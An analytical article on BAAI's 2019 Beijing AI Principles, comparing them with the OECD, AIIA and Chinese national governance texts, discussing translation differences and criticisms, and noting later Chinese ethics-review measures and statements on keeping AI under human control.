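| Research and development | Do Good | Benefit society, humanity and the environment |
| | For Humanity | Serve human values; respect privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights |
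| | Be Responsible | Consider ethical, legal and social risks, and act to reduce them |
| | Control Risks | Make systems more robust, reliable and controllable; keep data secure |
| | Be Ethical | Reduce bias; make systems more transparent, traceable and accountable |
| | Be Diverse and Inclusive | Benefit as many people as possible, especially those whom developers easily overlook |
| | Open and Share | Build open platforms, avoid monopolies and spread the benefits |
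| Use | Use Wisely and Properly | Know how to operate a system and what effects it may have |
| | Informed-consent | Obtain the consent of the people affected; let them withdraw data if something unexpected happens |
| | Education and Training | Help people adapt psychologically, emotionally and technically |
| Governance | Optimizing Employment | Take care with applications that could greatly affect jobs; explore new forms of work |
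| | Harmony and Cooperation | Cooperate across fields, organisations and regions; avoid a "malicious AI race" |
| | Adaptation and Moderation | Revise rules as AI develops, and match them to its stage of development |
| | Subdivision and Implementation | Write more specific guidelines for particular fields; apply the principles throughout the life cycle of AI |
| | Long-term Planning | Study the risks of AGI and superintelligence, and plan to keep AI beneficial |

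The first group is for researchers and developers, and the second is mainly for users and other "stakeholders". The Beijing AI Principles do not specify who should carry out the governance principles. For instance, cooperation "should be actively developed", which could be a job for a ministry, a company or a university.

### The governance clauses

Harmony and Cooperation has the widest scope. Its aims are to avoid a "malicious AI race", share experience of governance and deal jointly with AI's effects. BAAI did not define the term or say whether it meant a race between countries or between companies. The word "malicious" suggests that ordinary competition was acceptable. Objecting to competition as such would have been awkward for BAAI, because China aimed to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, as MERICS notes, and Beijing had founded BAAI partly to help the city compete.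 Neither the AIIA pledge nor the National Governance Principles mentions an AI race.

The clause ends with the philosophy of "Optimizing Symbiosis". In *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, Zhu (2022) takes this to mean symbiosis between humans and AI, and quotes an interview in which Zeng called human-centred principles "somewhat short-sighted" because future AI systems might become conscious or become moral agents, and humans would then need to change as well. The clause itself mentions none of this, and a reader without Zeng's explanation would probably take it as a call for institutions to work together.

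Zeng later took the idea to UNESCO as a member of the expert group working on its recommendation on AI ethics. According to Zhu, several Asian and African experts and government representatives approved "harmonious symbiosis" as a core value. Other representatives would not accept the terms "harmony" and "a community with a shared future for mankind". The version that all 193 member states adopted uses "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies" instead.

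Optimizing Employment is stronger than its title suggests. BAAI wanted an "inclusive attitude" to AI's effects on jobs, but a "cautious attitude" to promoting applications that could have a huge effect. A company that followed this principle might have to hold back a profitable product. The AIIA pledge deals instead with retraining people whose jobs AI has already replaced. The National Governance Principles do not mention employment.

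Adaptation and Moderation is partly a warning against too much regulation. Governance should match the "development status" of AI so that it does not hinder its "proper utilization", while ensuring that AI benefits society and nature. A regulator could use the clause to justify stricter rules for mature systems, and a company could use it to argue that rules for new ones are premature. The national text has a similar principle called "agile governance".

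Long-term Planning covers AGI, superintelligence and "Augmented Intelligence". The last term usually means AI that assists human thinking, so it is odd to list it with the other two, and the drafters did not explain it. The clause is also fairly undemanding, since it sets no limits on building such systems. In New America's translation, the national text is less specific about the technology.

| | Beijing AI Principles, 25 May | National Governance Principles, 17 June |
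|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "Augmented Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Superintelligence" | "increasingly advanced AI" |
| Research | Encourage continuous research on potential risks | Continue to research and anticipate potential risks |
| Further step | Consider "strategic designs" | None specified |
| Aim | AI that always benefits society and nature | AI that always moves in a direction that benefits society |

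Translation does not explain the difference. Another English version, on the website of the Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019), has "higher level of AI in the future". The expert committee (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会) wrote 未来更高级人工智能, "more advanced AI of the future", in the Chinese text. Zeng and Huang sat on that committee, so it must have known the more specific terms. Its members may have found superintelligence too speculative for a document linked to a ministry, or may have wanted a broader phrase. No member appears to have explained the choice.

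The AIIA draft has the most practical clause on control. Its signatories would make sure that humans could supervise a system and promptly take it over, to avoid the effects of "loss of system control". The draft does not name AGI or superintelligence either.

### Titles and translations

The Chinese title presents the text as a consensus, but the English title does not. The Chinese title is also easy to confuse with that of UNESCO's *Beijing Consensus on artificial intelligence and education* (2019), which was produced at a conference on AI in education in Beijing from 16 to 18 May 2019, a week before BAAI's launch. According to UNESCO's Chinese edition, the participants came from more than 100 member states and included 50 ministers and deputy ministers. The UNESCO document had much wider international backing than BAAI's, but it dealt only with education.

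The preamble of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) exists in two English versions. The copy on the website of Zeng's centre has "community of common destiny" and "mankind", while a reprint in a German data-protection journal has "human community with a shared future" and "humankind". Both "community" phrases almost certainly translate the same Chinese phrase, 人类命运共同体. That phrase appears in the national text, where New America translated it as "common destiny" and the version from the Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences has "shared future".

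Both versions seem to date from the first weeks. The analyst Elsa Kania noted the phrase "common destiny" in a tweet on 30 May, which Packt Hub reproduced, but Packt Hub's own summary from early June uses "humankind" and "shared future". BAAI may have revised the English to match the state media's usual wording, since China Daily published the "shared future" version of the national text.

The principles also have "mankind" in one copy and "humankind" in the other, and the reprint cuts off the last sentence after "society", so its readers would not know that Long-term Planning covers nature too. The wording otherwise matches, including the ungrammatical rule that AI should not "be used to against, utilize or harm human beings". A blogger, greentfrapp, compared the English with the Chinese original in *Beijing's AI Principles* and found no significant difference apart from some mistranslations.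 The check was probably quick, because greentfrapp's own list leaves out Control Risks.

### The OECD, industry and national texts

The OECD principles of 22 May had far more authority than BAAI's. According to *From What to How*, the organisation's 36 member countries and six others formally agreed to adopt them. No government had publicly committed itself to BAAI's principles. The OECD text consists of five values and five recommendations to policymakers. The Beijing text is more detailed, and TechNode thought it had "more substance" because each OECD point was a single sentence, while BAAI dealt separately with research, use and governance and acknowledged the risks of AGI.

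The AIIA's draft of 31 May, which New America translated in full, has 18 articles. It is a pledge by companies, universities and other bodies, and it is often more concrete than the Beijing text. BAAI wanted systems to be "as fair as possible", whereas AIIA's signatories would keep testing algorithms for discrimination by race, gender, nationality, age and religion. They would also give extra protection to children's data and carry out ethical reviews of their work. In the Nesta essay, Danit Gal singles out the article on ethical reviews and industry supervision as unique in China and abroad because it introduced some enforcement and oversight. But New America found it unclear whether all of AIIA's members would sign a final version.

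The National Governance Principles are closer to the Beijing text in content. Both oppose monopolies of data and platforms and provide for people to withdraw their data. Zhu adds that all three Chinese texts include diversity and openness among their main principles.

The two texts differ more on individual rights. BAAI listed dignity, freedom and autonomy among the things AI should respect, but none of those words appears in the national text. Both English versions of the national text include "human rights", but the Chinese is 人类权益, which is closer to "the rights and interests of humanity" than to 人权, the standard term for human rights. MERICS warns against reading liberal democratic values into the phrase, and takes "societal security", in the same sentence of the national text, to mean stability as the Communist Party defines it.

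The committee also included strict obedience to the law and "full respect for each country's principles and practices", neither of which is in the Beijing text. On these points the national principles look more like a state document than the Beijing principles do, which look more like the work of researchers.

### The resemblance to Western frameworks

Jessica Morley and colleagues wrote in *From What to How* that the Beijing principles, "when read in full", bear a "remarkable similarity" to a framework that was emerging from European and other Western texts. The framework's five themes are doing good, avoiding harm, respecting human autonomy, justice, and "explicability", which means making AI understandable and accountable. A table in the paper places For Humanity under autonomy, for example, and Be Responsible and Control Risks under avoiding harm.

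But the table covers only six of the fifteen principles, leaving out Open and Share and all eight principles on use and governance. The match is convincing for the six, although the themes are so broad that most texts on AI ethics would fit them. The sorting also depends on judgement. Morley and colleagues treat Be Diverse and Inclusive as part of justice. Zhu starts from a different list of five widely shared principles and counts diversity as an addition to that list, even though the list also includes justice and fairness.

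Optimizing Employment, Harmony and Cooperation, Adaptation and Moderation, and Long-term Planning fit the framework poorly because they are mostly about how a society should manage AI, while the framework is mostly about the qualities of a good AI system. Similar concerns also appear in Western texts. The OECD's recommendations to policymakers, which the table also omits, deal with jobs and international cooperation. The Asilomar AI Principles, from a 2017 conference in California, cover superintelligence and say that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety.

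In the Nesta essay, Gal therefore goes too far in calling the Beijing text's long-term outlook "unique among other global principles". That outlook was still rare, since Zeng's survey had found that most sets of principles left out AGI and superintelligence. "Optimizing Symbiosis" and the "community of common destiny" are more likely to be distinctively Chinese. The claim of similarity holds well for the research principles but is too strong for the whole text.

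### Criticism of the content

Some critics objected that the principles conflicted with how China was already using AI. In a tweet of 29 May, which Packt Hub reproduced, Sherry Wong pointed to human rights violations in Xinjiang and asked whether the principles were "just for AGI". TechNode also found the text hard to take seriously given state surveillance. It cited a 2018 paper on AI models that could identify a person's ethnicity. The paper had funding from a Chinese state science foundation.

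TechNode still thought that the drafters had probably written in good faith and had invited the rest of the world to an open discussion by publishing in English. That is a good reason to talk to the drafters, but it does not answer the objection about surveillance. MERICS explains that China's leadership sees no contradiction between the principles and surveillance, because it ranks security and stability above privacy and individual rights.

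BAAI did not write that ranking into its text. The text makes no exception for security, and its "For Humanity" and "Informed-consent" principles, read literally, would rule out secret ethnic profiling. But the principles never mention the police or the government, which made them easy for officials to ignore.

Vagueness was the other main complaint. TechNode called the text "yet another list of feel-good sentiments", and greentfrapp thought the general language might imply a lack of effort. In the Nesta essay, however, Gal praised the text's "detailed and action-oriented goals". The wording mostly supports the critics, because none of the principles contains a test, a threshold or a deadline. The mechanism for withdrawing data and services comes closest to a concrete measure.

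The best defence of the Beijing AI Principles is that the drafters knew the text was incomplete. In the principle "Subdivision and Implementation", they called for "more specific and detailed guidelines" for particular fields. One later example is the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Artificial Intelligence for Children*, although it is also a set of principles rather than rules.

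BAAI had no means of enforcing its principles. This weakness was common. Morley and colleagues pointed out that, without a legal basis, nothing stopped a country or company from switching to a more convenient set of principles. China's national ethical norms of September 2021 did not solve the problem. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in the introduction to its translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), that the norms did not specify any enforcement measures or punishments.

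In April 2026 ten Chinese government departments issued binding trial measures, which Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) translates. Universities, companies and other bodies working on AI must set up ethics committees, which normally have 30 days to decide on a project that may pose ethical risks. Projects on an official list need a second review by experts. Reviewers must consider, among other things, whether users can control a system and intervene in it. A pilot programme followed in May, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

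Official language on long-term risk has also become more direct. In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain "always under human control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American AI safety organisation, also quotes him calling for measures to "forestall loss of control". An expert in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech thought this explicit reference was new. The measures and the speech share some concerns with Control Risks and Long-term Planning, but there is no evidence that the Beijing AI Principles caused either.
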